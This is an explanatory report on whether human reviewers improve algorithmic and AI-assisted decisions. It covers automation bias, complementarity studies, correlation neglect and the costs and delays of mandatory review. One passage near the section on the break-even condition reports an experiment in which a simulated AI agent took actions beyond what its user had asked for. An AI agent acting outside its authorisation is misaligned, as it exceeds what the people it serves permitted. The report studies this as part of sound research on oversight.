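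Professionals with their own evidence and aims do not automatically follow a score, and studies of courts have found mixed effects. Lee and colleagues summarize work by Stevenson and Doleac on Virginia, where higher risk scores led judges to impose longer sentences. But the judges were lenient toward young defendants despite their high scores, and they used the scores less over time. In a randomized trial by Imai and colleagues, giving judges a pretrial risk assessment had little overall effect on their decisions.

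### Why people follow wrong outputs

One reason is that checking takes effort and a good system rarely seems to need it. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a recruiter deciding whether to interview a candidate. In a simplified version of the model, she can accept an algorithm's recommendation without effort, or she can study the application, which takes effort but always reveals the right answer. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to her, the effort of checking subtracts C from that value, and the recommendation is right with probability q. Accepting is then worth q on average and checking is worth 1 − C, so she checks only if q is less than 1 − C.

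Suppose C is 0.2. If the algorithm is right 75 percent of the time, she checks every application and makes no mistakes. If it is right 85 percent of the time, she checks none and makes mistakes in 15 percent of cases, so the better algorithm leads to worse decisions. This result depends on her being very accurate when she checks. If she were right only 80 percent of the time when she checked, the employer would be better off if she accepted the 85 percent algorithm's recommendations.

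The recruiter is acting rationally, because the saved effort is worth more to her than the lost accuracy. But at a benefits agency, the clerk saves the effort while the claimant suffers from the mistake.

Dell'Acqua tested the model on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 job applications for mathematical ability. The applications described real people whose mathematics test scores he already had. He randomly assigned the recruiters to work with no algorithm or with one that was right about 75 percent, about 85 percent, or 100 percent of the time, and told those with an algorithm how accurate it was. Recruiters with the 85 percent algorithm spent less time on each application than those with the 75 percent algorithm.

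The evidence that recruiters given the 85 percent algorithm also made worse decisions is weaker. They scored lower on a measure that accounted for their confidence in each decision, but the difference in the share of correct decisions was not statistically significant. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that Dell'Acqua's instructions also praised the 85 percent algorithm more warmly, so the recruiters may have been responding to the praise. People probably check less when they believe a system is good, but the experiment is not a strong reason to give them a worse one.

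Anchoring can distort a decision even when the reviewer works hard. Suppose the clerk sees "deny" before she opens the file. She now expects the claimant to be ineligible and looks for facts that fit. She takes the remark about unsafe staffing as a general complaint, not as the reason the claimant quit. Since everything seems to fit, she stops reading early. She then treats her reading as confirmation of the recommendation, although the recommendation shaped it, and so counts the same evidence twice.

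The eye-tracking study supports this account's claim about where people look. Memory may also suffer. In flight simulations, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots who described their decisions tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. But a reviewer may move toward a score without anchoring on it, because she should adjust her judgment if the score tells her something new. The admissions officers' decisions also show that anchoring is not inevitable. If the officers had anchored strongly on the displayed score, the higher score should have helped applicants.

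A reviewer may also follow an output she doubts because it protects her from blame. Albright uses this to explain why Kentucky judges became more lenient once the law attached a recommendation to risk levels they could already see. A judge may face criticism if a defendant she releases is arrested again, but if she detains him, nobody will find out whether he would have stayed out of trouble.

A recommendation could change the judge's decision without changing the score or her opinion of the defendant. Suppose that detaining someone burdens her with 1 unit of effort or guilt, and that a rearrest brings her 5 units of blame. She releases people when their risk of rearrest multiplied by 5 is less than 1, so their risk must be below 20 percent. If a recommendation to release lets her share the responsibility and halves the blame to 2.5 units, she will release people with a risk below 40 percent.

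Albright's evidence that the recommendation affected judges' decisions is stronger than her evidence that blame explains the effect. If blame does explain it, the effect is not necessarily harmful, because judges who feared criticism may have been detaining too many people before, and the recommendation would have corrected that. But a recommendation can also protect judges from blame when it is wrong, and better information would not remove their incentive to use that protection.

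Responsibility seems to matter outside the courts too. Skitka found that students made more errors if they felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the task. For doctors, the threat of blame can encourage either accepting or rejecting a recommendation. Sánchez notes that a doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for disregarding available information after rejecting a right one. At the Allegheny hotline, by contrast, staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop a marked call, which favored agreement.

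### Why people also reject good outputs

People often fail to benefit from a machine's output even when it is right, which too much trust alone would not explain. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, had a median score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

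Dell'Acqua's recruiters also rejected good advice. By Collins's reading of the results, recruiters were right 72 percent of the time without an algorithm and 74 percent of the time with the algorithm that was right in 85 percent of cases. The recruiters who used it must therefore have rejected at least one in eight of its correct recommendations, and more if they corrected any of its mistakes. Skitka's students followed most of the wrong instructions, yet they underrated their aid. They thought it gave correct instructions about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent.

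Two rates help explain how the same people can seem both too trusting and too skeptical. The catch rate is the share of a model's wrong outputs that a reviewer corrects, and the false override rate is the share of its right outputs that she wrongly changes. Suppose a model is right about 900 of 1,000 claims, and a clerk overrides one recommendation in five regardless of whether it is right. She corrects 20 of the 100 wrong recommendations and wrongly changes 180 of the 900 right ones. A researcher who studies only the wrong recommendations will see that she followed 80 percent of them and conclude that she has automation bias, while one who studies only the right recommendations will find 180 needless overrides and conclude that she has algorithm aversion.

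She cannot tell the right recommendations from the wrong ones. If she becomes more skeptical and overrides two recommendations in five, she will correct 40 claims and spoil 360. If she becomes more trusting and overrides one in twenty, she will correct 5 and spoil 45. Changing how much she trusts the recommendations cannot make her overrides useful unless she also gets better at choosing them.

The least experienced radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues showed little ability to tell wrong suggestions from right ones. They gave the correct rating for about 20 percent of the images with wrong suggestions and an incorrect rating for about 20 percent of those with right ones. They may have been somewhat better at spotting wrong suggestions than this, because correcting one required them to find the right rating and not just doubt the suggested one. For the most experienced radiologists,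 the figures were 46 and 18 percent. They did better almost entirely because they caught more errors, as they were only slightly more likely to accept right suggestions.

Some reviewers may do worse than chance at choosing when to intervene. Lee and colleagues summarize an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate.

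### Remedies at the moment of judgment

A remedy should therefore raise the catch rate without raising the false override rate enough to cancel the gain. Most experiments measure only part of this.

Training helps with some errors. In a further flight experiment, Skitka taught some students about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. These students followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training, but they missed as many of the events that the aid had not announced. Telling other students only that they must verify every instruction had no reliable effect on either kind of error. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction had no reliable effect either, and neither did having a second student share the monitoring. An agency should not assume that adding another reviewer or a warning label will prevent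 these errors.

The physicians in Pakistan had much longer training and still followed bad advice. Every participant had taken the course, however, so untrained physicians might have done even worse. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, found that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. Telling people that they will have to answer for their performance may not work either, since Mosier and colleagues found that it had no significant effect on pilots. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but perhaps careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

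Asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the output deals with anchoring more directly. The clerk would read the file, record a provisional decision, and only then see the recommendation. The recommendation could not affect which facts she looked for, and the agency could compare her provisional and final decisions to see how often the output changed her mind. This takes time, though, because she has to examine the whole file without using the output to decide where to look.

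A reviewer who judges first may also become attached to her own answer. Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians may have gained so little from GPT-4 partly because they anchored on their initial diagnoses and dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with them, but the trial did not test that explanation. Sánchez favors forming a view before consulting the system, but presents the benefit as a hypothesis. The argument for judging first is strongest when the reviewer is good at the task without help. The breast-screening readers, for example, performed better unaided than after misleading prompts.

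Explanations might help a reviewer find the step where a model went wrong. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI and 7.2 points more often than those who saw only the diagnosis.

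Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the model's reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct its errors, but their figures give little support for this. Radiologists who saw the reasoning gave the same answer as the model in 30 percent of the cases where it was wrong, compared with 25 to 31 percent for those who saw the diagnosis alone. The model was also right more often when it produced the reasoning, in 80 percent of cases instead of 75, which may account for part of the benefit. An analysis that adjusted for the model's accuracy still favored the reasoning, but the advantage was no longer significant when the researchers looked only at cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format.

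The ranked list did more harm when its first diagnosis was wrong, since radiologists then gave that diagnosis in 63 to 80 percent of cases. This is surprising because doctors often use such lists to keep alternatives in mind. It suggests that an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing even when its format is supposed to encourage doubt. However, the cases the model got wrong differed between formats, and some may have been harder for both the radiologists and the model.

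A confidence signal is meant to show the reviewer which outputs need her attention. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), the team behind the earlier trial in Pakistan, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. They again planted errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light. Each rating averaged the assessments of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, although the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

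This is the most promising of these remedies because it addresses the difficulty of telling right outputs from wrong ones. Jovchevski and colleagues likewise report that automation bias tends to be worse when users get no indication of confidence in individual cases. The trial does not show whether the case-by-case ratings or the general accuracy figure produced the benefit. The ratings also gave physicians what amounted to a second opinion, rather than just a reminder to think. People may still give a confident score less weight than it deserves, and a second opinion from other models is of little use when they make the same mistake as the first.

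## Whether a person and a model together do better than either alone

A reviewer who follows some wrong outputs and rejects some right ones can still be worth having, as long as she corrects more mistakes than she makes. To find out whether she does, researchers measure how accurate a person and a model are together. They compare the result with one of two baselines, and the choice of baseline matters a great deal.

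### Two comparisons

Suppose the benefits agency's clerks decide 800 of every 1,000 claims correctly on their own, the model alone gets 900 right, and clerks who see the model's recommendation get 850 right. Clerks who see the recommendation make 50 fewer mistakes than clerks working alone, but 50 more than the model alone. The agency could call the system a success if it reported only the first comparison.

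Complementarity means that a person and a model together do better than either does alone. If accuracy is the only reason to require human review, the review has to meet this standard. An agency whose clerks and model are less accurate together than one of them is alone could make fewer mistakes by using only that one. If the two together are more accurate than the clerks alone but not the model alone, that justifies giving clerks the model's output, but not requiring a clerk to approve it.

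Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) note in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* that comparing the combination with the person alone makes sense where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. This justifies the comparison for a hospital that has to obey a rule against full automation, but not for a legislature deciding whether to adopt one, because that reasoning assumes the rule is already in place.

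Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove what it takes for a person and a model to make yes-or-no decisions better together than either does alone, when the model is more accurate than the person. If the answer stands whenever the two agree, the combination differs from the model only where the person overrides it. Each override either corrects a mistake or creates one, so the combination beats the model only if more than half of the overrides are right. A combination that beats the model also beats the person, because the person is less accurate than the model.

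The more accurate a model is, the harder it is for a person to improve on its decisions. If a model is right about 900 of 1,000 claims, a clerk who wrongly changes 2 percent of its right answers adds 18 errors, so she must correct at least 19 of the model's 100 errors to improve the overall result. If the model is right about 980 claims, wrongly changing 2 percent of its right answers adds almost 20 errors, and she must correct all 20 of the model's errors to make any improvement.

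### Experiments from 2020 to 2023

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments used different scales, so the team converted each result to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread, with a small correction for small samples. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

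People with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23, confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The losses came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27), as a clerk does when she pays or denies a claim. In tasks that involved creating something, such as text or an image, the combination did slightly better than either alone (g = 0.19), but there were few such results and the gain could be due to chance.

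It mattered even more who was better at the task. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, in which the AI was right 73 percent of the time on two different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
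|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. Arithmetic may also explain part of the difference. If each task is a choice between two answers, and the person's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, the person will be right in about 31 percent of their disagreements about hotel reviews and about 61 percent of those about birds. She could therefore stick to her own answer in every disagreement about birds and still be right more often than not, but on the reviews she would need to pick out the minority of disagreements in which she is right.

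In the seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analyzed, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The combination did better than either alone in three studies, all of which had clinicians who were slightly more accurate than the AI to begin with. In the other four, the AI was more accurate, and clinicians who kept their own diagnosis when the AI disagreed were wrong more often than right.

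Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But by their own counts, clinicians in four of the seven studies ended up wrong far more often by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice, perhaps because they had already committed themselves to a diagnosis. In one of the four, radiologists who disagreed with the AI about knee scans kept their own answer 91 percent of the time when it was right and 84 percent when it was wrong. They gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one 21 times, but kept a wrong answer against the AI's right one 238 times. Researchers simulated the AI in five of the seven studies, including all four of these, so its mistakes may not resemble those of a real system.

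The average result is a poor guide for any particular agency, because results varied greatly between experiments. One reason may be that most participants had little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 74 publications behind the pooled results. The typical study had one session, about 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 gave participants feedback on whether their answers were right.

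In studies with feedback, the combination did somewhat better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), and in studies without it, somewhat worse (g = −0.17), though either effect could be zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, the combination clearly did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.31). With both, it tended to do better (g = 0.3), but this estimate rests on only 24 results and is also compatible with a small loss. Explanations may help people only if they find out when an explanation was wrong.

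No study randomly varied whether participants got feedback, so Berger and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. Feedback is also much harder to provide in a benefits office than in a laboratory, because a clerk who wrongly denies a claim may never learn of the mistake.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A radiology experiment explains in more detail why people gain so little from a model that is better than they are. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of real patients and estimated the probability of various abnormalities. Depending on the experimental condition, they also received an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, whereas the AI used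 only the X-ray. The reference answer for each case was the average of estimates by five experienced chest radiologists who saw both the X-ray and the history.

The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4 percent, so they had useful information that the AI lacked, as the first two premises of the argument for review require. They still gained nothing on average from combining that information with the AI's predictions.

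The radiologists' estimates moved about 18 percent closer to the AI's predictions when they could see them, so they were not ignoring it. Seeing the predictions improved their estimates when the AI gave an abnormality a low probability and worsened them when it gave an intermediate one, and the two effects roughly canceled out. The potential gain from combining the two was modest in any case. On a measure of accuracy that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect, the AI alone scored 0.85, and a statistical formula that combined its predictions with the radiologists' unaided estimates scored 0.88.

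Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, although both came largely from the same X-rays. Of these mistakes, only the second, known as correlation neglect, can explain the harm, because a radiologist who moves too little toward the right answer still ends up closer to it than she started.

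Suppose a claim is as likely to be valid as invalid before anyone examines it. The clerk finds evidence that is four times as common among invalid claims, which makes the odds 4 to 1 that this one is invalid. The model also returns odds of 4 to 1. If it used independent evidence, she should multiply the two to get odds of 16 to 1, a probability of about 94 percent. But if it used the same payroll record that she did, she has learned nothing from it, and the odds are still 4 to 1, or 80 percent. An agency that requires 90 percent certainty before it denies a claim should deny this one in the first case and pay it in the second.

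Seeing a second signal never makes an ideal reasoner's decisions worse on average. She knows how it relates to her own evidence, so she ignores whatever it repeats and uses whatever is new. She gains whenever the new information could change her decision for the better. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the gain can be, using the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people. If only one of them has examined a patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5 percent. If both flag it on independent evidence, the chance is 83 percent.

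If a reviewer double-counts evidence that the model also used, she can lose the benefit of the extra evidence that justified having a reviewer. Suppose the agency denies any claim that is more likely than not to be invalid. The payroll record makes the odds 4 to 1 that a claim is invalid, but the clerk also has a letter of a kind that is six times as common among valid claims as among invalid ones. The odds are now 4 to 6, so she should pay. If she then sees the model's 4 to 1 and does not realize that it came from the same payroll record, she will arrive at 16 to 6 and deny a claim that she would have rightly paid without the model.

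She can also do worse than the model alone. Suppose the model has both the record and the letter, while the clerk has only the record. The model's odds are 4 to 6, so it recommends payment. The clerk multiplies them by her own 4 to 1, gets 16 to 6 and overrides the recommendation. She is relying only on the record, which the model has already taken into account, and overrides like this will be wrong 60 percent of the time.

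Amin and colleagues turn this into a general model. A person and an AI each estimate an unknown quantity from a pool of equally informative clues. The person knows how reliable each estimate is, but treats them as independent even though some clues are in both. Suppose she has 100 clues, that general background knowledge is worth another 100, and that she already has 40 percent of the AI's clues. Their formulas then give the following average squared errors, where background knowledge alone would give an error of 1:

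| Who decides | AI with 120 clues | AI with 200 clues |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| AI alone | 0.455 | 0.333 |
| Person with AI, counting shared clues twice | 0.406 | 0.350 |
| Person with AI, reasoning ideally | 0.395 | 0.327 |

With the weaker AI, the person and the AI together are more accurate than either alone, despite the double counting. With the stronger AI, she is still much more accurate than she would be by herself, but less accurate than the AI alone. Even if she reasoned ideally, she would add very little to the stronger AI's accuracy. If she already had more than half of the AI's clues, a weak enough AI would make her less accurate than she was without it.

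Amin and colleagues conclude that replacing people will eventually be more accurate as AI improves, unless people also learn to use it better. But this assumes that the AI can keep acquiring clues. If it has no way to find out whether a workplace was unsafe, it may never become accurate enough to replace people. Their model also supports building AI to predict what people miss, so that its output repeats less of what they know. Alex Moehring, a co-author of the radiology experiment, proposes the same thing in an interview (Krass, 2025, *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*). He also cautions that his results concern algorithms that classify cases, not generative AI, for which researchers have no comparable standard of ideal use.

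### Doctors using language models

Studies of language models have had to rely on simpler comparisons of scores. In the trial described in the previous section, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 alone easily outscored physicians both with and without it. Physicians with GPT-4 scored an estimated 2 percentage points higher than those without it, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial did not even establish that the model helped physicians.

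The model's lead would probably be smaller in a clinic. The researchers gave everyone written cases that already contained the patient's history, examination and test results, so nobody had to work out what to ask. They also refined GPT-4's instructions over several attempts before testing it alone, whereas the physicians had to use it as best they could within an hour. Most of the score did not depend on the final diagnosis. Physicians earned points for listing evidence for and against each possibility and for proposing next steps, and a language model can easily produce thorough lists of these.

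*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a study in which 13 Spanish family physicians conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients in the spring of 2025. In about half of the consultations, chosen at random, an assistant built on GPT-4o followed the conversation and suggested questions and diagnoses. Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses per consultation. After statistical adjustment, their submissions included the correct diagnosis in 74.6 percent of consultations with the assistant and 62.3 percent without it.

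This is good evidence that the assistant helped in these conditions, though the physicians working without it could not consult reference material, which they could do in practice. One author works for the company that makes the assistant. Cusacovich and colleagues also compared the physicians with the assistant's own suggestions and found no significant difference, so they do not claim that physicians and the assistant together do better than either alone. The estimate is too imprecise to show that the two were equally accurate.

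The assistant still relied on a physician, because it generated its diagnoses by listening to consultations in which the physician chose the questions. Such a comparison can show whether the physician's final judgment improves on the software's, but not what would happen if nobody interviewed the patient. Likewise, a benefits agency might need a clerk to ask the questions even if a model could use the answers better.

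The benefit also depended on how hard the case was. Assistance raised accuracy by about 44 percentage points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by about 8 points in the easiest quarter. The true difference may be smaller, because Cusacovich and colleagues defined a hard case as one that unassisted physicians got wrong. Some cases will have counted as hard only because a few physicians happened to get them wrong, and any new group would have done better on those even without assistance.

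### Judges using a risk score

Judges outperformed the algorithm in the randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, by Imai and colleagues, which the previous section mentioned. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzed interim data on 1,891 cases in which judges either released a defendant on a signed promise to return or required cash bail. In randomly selected cases, the judges received a recommendation and a risk score based on age and criminal history.

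As in the study by Angelova and colleagues, nobody can observe how defendants required to post bail would have behaved if the judge had released them on a signature. Random assignment partly solves this problem. The cases with and without a recommendation should contain about the same share of defendants who would break the rules if released. If judges with the recommendation release fewer of these defendants, they must have required bail from more of them. The researchers can therefore estimate the difference in error rates even though they cannot observe either rate. The algorithm decided no cases alone in the trial, so to compare it with the judges, the researchers calculated the best and worst results consistent with the data.

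The recommendations made judges agree with the algorithm somewhat more often, in about 75 percent of cases instead of 70, but did not significantly improve their accuracy. Judges were significantly better than the algorithm alone at identifying who would miss court or commit a violent crime, whether or not they had seen its recommendation. By the standard of complementarity, then, the county gained no detectable benefit from giving judges the recommendations.

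This seems to conflict with Angelova and colleagues, who found that most bail judges did worse than an algorithm. But they held release rates equal, so they tested only how well the judges and the algorithm ranked defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the algorithm's recommendations as they stood. It recommended cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, while judges working without it required bail in about 25 percent. Many of its errors were recommendations of bail for people who would have caused no trouble. A county could reduce those errors without human review by raising the algorithm's threshold for recommending bail. The judges in this study may also have been unusually good, since those in Angelova and colleagues' study varied widely in skill.

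Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed the wider research and conclude that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, which limits both the good and the harm they can have done.

### Limits of the evidence

Most of these experiments give the person and the model nearly the same information. This makes the comparison fair, but it removes the main reason to expect a reviewer to help. A clerk judging a fixed file in a laboratory cannot, for example, call the employer. The radiology experiment avoided this problem by adding clinical history, which helped. Experiments without such information probably understate what a well-informed reviewer could contribute, although they may be realistic for an agency whose clerks see only the form the model used.

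The participants are another limitation. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled include doctors, students and people recruited online for small payments. The type of participant made no significant difference to the pooled results, but someone who has just learned to spot fake hotel reviews has far less experience to draw on than a clerk who has done the same job for ten years.

The models are also old. The AI in the radiology experiment dates from 2019, and the two studies of doctors used GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The trial by Qazi and colleagues in the previous section used the newer ChatGPT-5.1, but all of its physicians had the model's advice, so it can't show how physicians would have done alone. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes for a reviewer to correct, and it may be able to use evidence that previously only people could interpret. Results from older models therefore probably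 overstate what a reviewer would add today, while fixed files understate it, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

Short experiments also miss how people change with practice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Over more than 100,000 scans, the share of the AI's positive findings that the radiologists rejected fell from 30 percent to 12 percent by the second year, with no change in patient mortality. The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it so carefully. To tell which, the hospital would need to know how many of the rejected findings and how many of the accepted ones were correct.

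## What mandatory review gains and what it costs, including delay

With those figures, the hospital could calculate its radiologists' catch rate and false override rate, and so tell whether it gained anything by having them check every finding. Blanket review, in which a person must review every case, is the hardest kind to justify under the fifth premise, that better decisions are worth the cost and delay. This is because it includes every case the model got right, where a reviewer can only confirm the answer or change it to a wrong one.

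### The break-even condition

Let e be the share of cases the model gets wrong, c the reviewer's catch rate and f her false override rate. She corrects c × e of all cases and spoils f × (1 − e) of them, so review reduces errors only if

c × e > f × (1 − e)

Suppose a clerk catches 50 percent of the model's errors and wrongly changes 2 percent of its right answers. Over 1,000 claims, her review has these effects:

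| Model's error rate | Errors without review | Errors she removes | Errors she adds | Errors with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 80 | 40 | 18.4 | 58.4 |
| 4% | 40 | 20 | 19.2 | 39.2 |
| 1% | 10 | 5 | 19.8 | 24.8 |

The clerk is equally good in every row. Rearranging the condition gives e > f / (c + f), so she reduces errors only if the model is wrong more than about 3.8 percent of the time. The agency should still want the best model, because with review it results in 24.8 errors rather than 58.4. But without review, that model would make only 10 errors.

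Few experiments measure both how often people block actions they should block and how often the same people block actions they should allow. One that does concerns software agents, which are AI systems that act on a person's behalf, for example by sending emails or buying things. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 34 people without a software background approve or deny each of the 18 actions in an agent's simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants blocked 59.6 percent of those and 5.9 percent of the actions the task required. Their review prevented far more mistakes than it caused, because more than a third of the actions were unauthorized. At the same two rates, review would have caused more mistakes than it prevented if fewer than about 9 percent of the actions had been unauthorized.

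### Weighing harm and cost

Some errors are worse than others. Suppose the agency requires review only when the model recommends denial. Every error the clerk corrects is then a wrongful denial, with harm D, and every error she adds is a wrongful payment, with harm P. If R is the cost of her time and W the harm of delay, the average net benefit of reviewing a case is

c × e × D − f × (1 − e) × P − R − W

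With the model that is wrong 1 percent of the time, the clerk prevents 5 wrongful denials per 1,000 recommendations but adds 19.8 wrongful payments. The agency from the first section considers a wrongful denial four times as bad as a wrongful payment, so by its weighting she prevents 20 units of harm and adds 19.8. Review therefore prevents about as much harm as it causes, before counting her pay and the delay.

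Reviewing a very accurate model can be justified if the errors that review prevents are much more harmful than the ones it adds. If the model is wrong once in 1,000 cases, the same clerk prevents on average half an error and adds about 20 in every 1,000 cases, so each error she prevents must be at least 40 times as bad as each one she adds. An unnecessary operation could easily be that much worse than a short postponement of a necessary one. The case for review is stronger when the harm can't be corrected later. A claimant who wins her appeal eventually gets her money, so reviewing her claim beforehand mainly spares her the months without it. But a reviewer doesn't get better at catching errors because they are more severe, and review prevents harm only when she catches them.

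*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) gives some idea of what review costs. The study simulates checks on applications for SNAP, the American food assistance program, after a caseworker has decided them but before any money goes out. In one state, experienced staff needed less than 5 minutes to check a household's income and about 7.5 minutes for a broader check. At the $40 an hour that Chohlas-Wood assumes, 1,000 reviews would cost roughly $3,300 to $5,000. For the clerk in the table, that is between $150 and $230 per net error avoided if the model is wrong 8 percent of the time, and more than $4,000 if it is wrong 4 percent of the time.

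Chohlas-Wood also assumes that an ordinary check of one part of a case has a 50 percent chance of correcting the errors there. But the simulated reviewers never change a right decision to a wrong one, so more review can only reduce errors in the simulation. An agency using these results to plan its own reviews would first need to measure how often reviewers overturn correct decisions.

### When errors become rare

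A real clerk's two rates probably change as the model improves. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched images for a target, such as a tumor in a scan. People were much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare than when they were present about half the time (g = −1.80), but they were not detectably worse at telling targets from everything else. They therefore missed more targets and usually raised fewer false alarms.

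Small studies reported the largest shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average. Still, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage check in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50 percent to 1 percent. Experience does not seem to prevent this effect, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too.

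Adding reviewers can lead to more missed targets. In one experiment in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), individuals missed more than half of the targets when targets made up 10 percent of cases. Combining several people's answers raised the miss rate further, because the majority was usually wrong about a target.

Reluctance to override can be sensible. In the standard statistical model of such tasks, the clerk can override fewer correct answers by demanding stronger evidence, but she then catches fewer errors. Suppose she reviews the model that is wrong 1 percent of the time and sets her standard of evidence to leave the fewest errors. She would catch about 11 percent of the model's errors and wrongly override about 0.05 percent of its correct answers. Over 1,000 claims, she would remove 1.1 errors and add 0.5. Her review would no longer do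 harm, but the agency would be paying for 1,000 reviews to avoid less than one error.

She may also put in less effort, like the recruiter in Dell'Acqua's model who stopped checking once the algorithm was good enough. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) reaches a similar result. It adds that two workers who are almost equally good at checking can behave very differently, because a small difference in skill can determine whether checking is worthwhile for them.

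The effect may differ in size for an agency's clerks, because reading a benefits file is not much like looking for a tumor. But an agency should not assume that a reviewer who caught half of an old model's errors will catch half of a better model's.

### How review creates delay

Review also makes people wait, and the wait can grow much faster than the workload. Suppose a reviewer can handle an average of 100 cases a day. Cases arrive at random, and some take longer than others. In the simplest mathematical model of such a queue, the mean time from a case's arrival to its decision, in days, is

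1 / (capacity − arrivals)

If 90 cases arrive a day, the mean time is 1 / (100 − 90), or 0.1 days. If arrivals rise by 10%, to 99 a day, the mean time becomes ten times as long, or one full day.

This happens because the reviewer cannot use the spare hours of a quiet morning to review cases that arrive in a busy afternoon. If she can review 100 cases a day and an average of 90 arrive, she soon clears any backlog. If an average of 99 arrive, the backlog lasts so long that the next busy afternoon adds to it. If the average is 100 or more, the backlog grows indefinitely.

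More careful review can also increase delay. Suppose 90 cases arrive a day and a reviewer can handle 100. If each review takes a tenth longer, perhaps because the agency has told her to read the original documents, her capacity falls to about 91 cases a day. The mean time from a case's arrival to the end of its review then rises from 0.1 days to 1.1. Spare capacity reduces delay. With 99 arrivals a day, raising capacity from 100 to 110 cases cuts the mean time from a day to less than a tenth of a day.

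Real offices have several reviewers, who can work overtime or take urgent cases first, so these figures are only illustrative. But a surge in applications can overwhelm an agency, as happened during the pandemic, when the share of unemployment payments made on time fell sharply. Chohlas-Wood warns that extra checks before payment could slow approvals and burden applicants with requests for documents, though the simulation measures neither.

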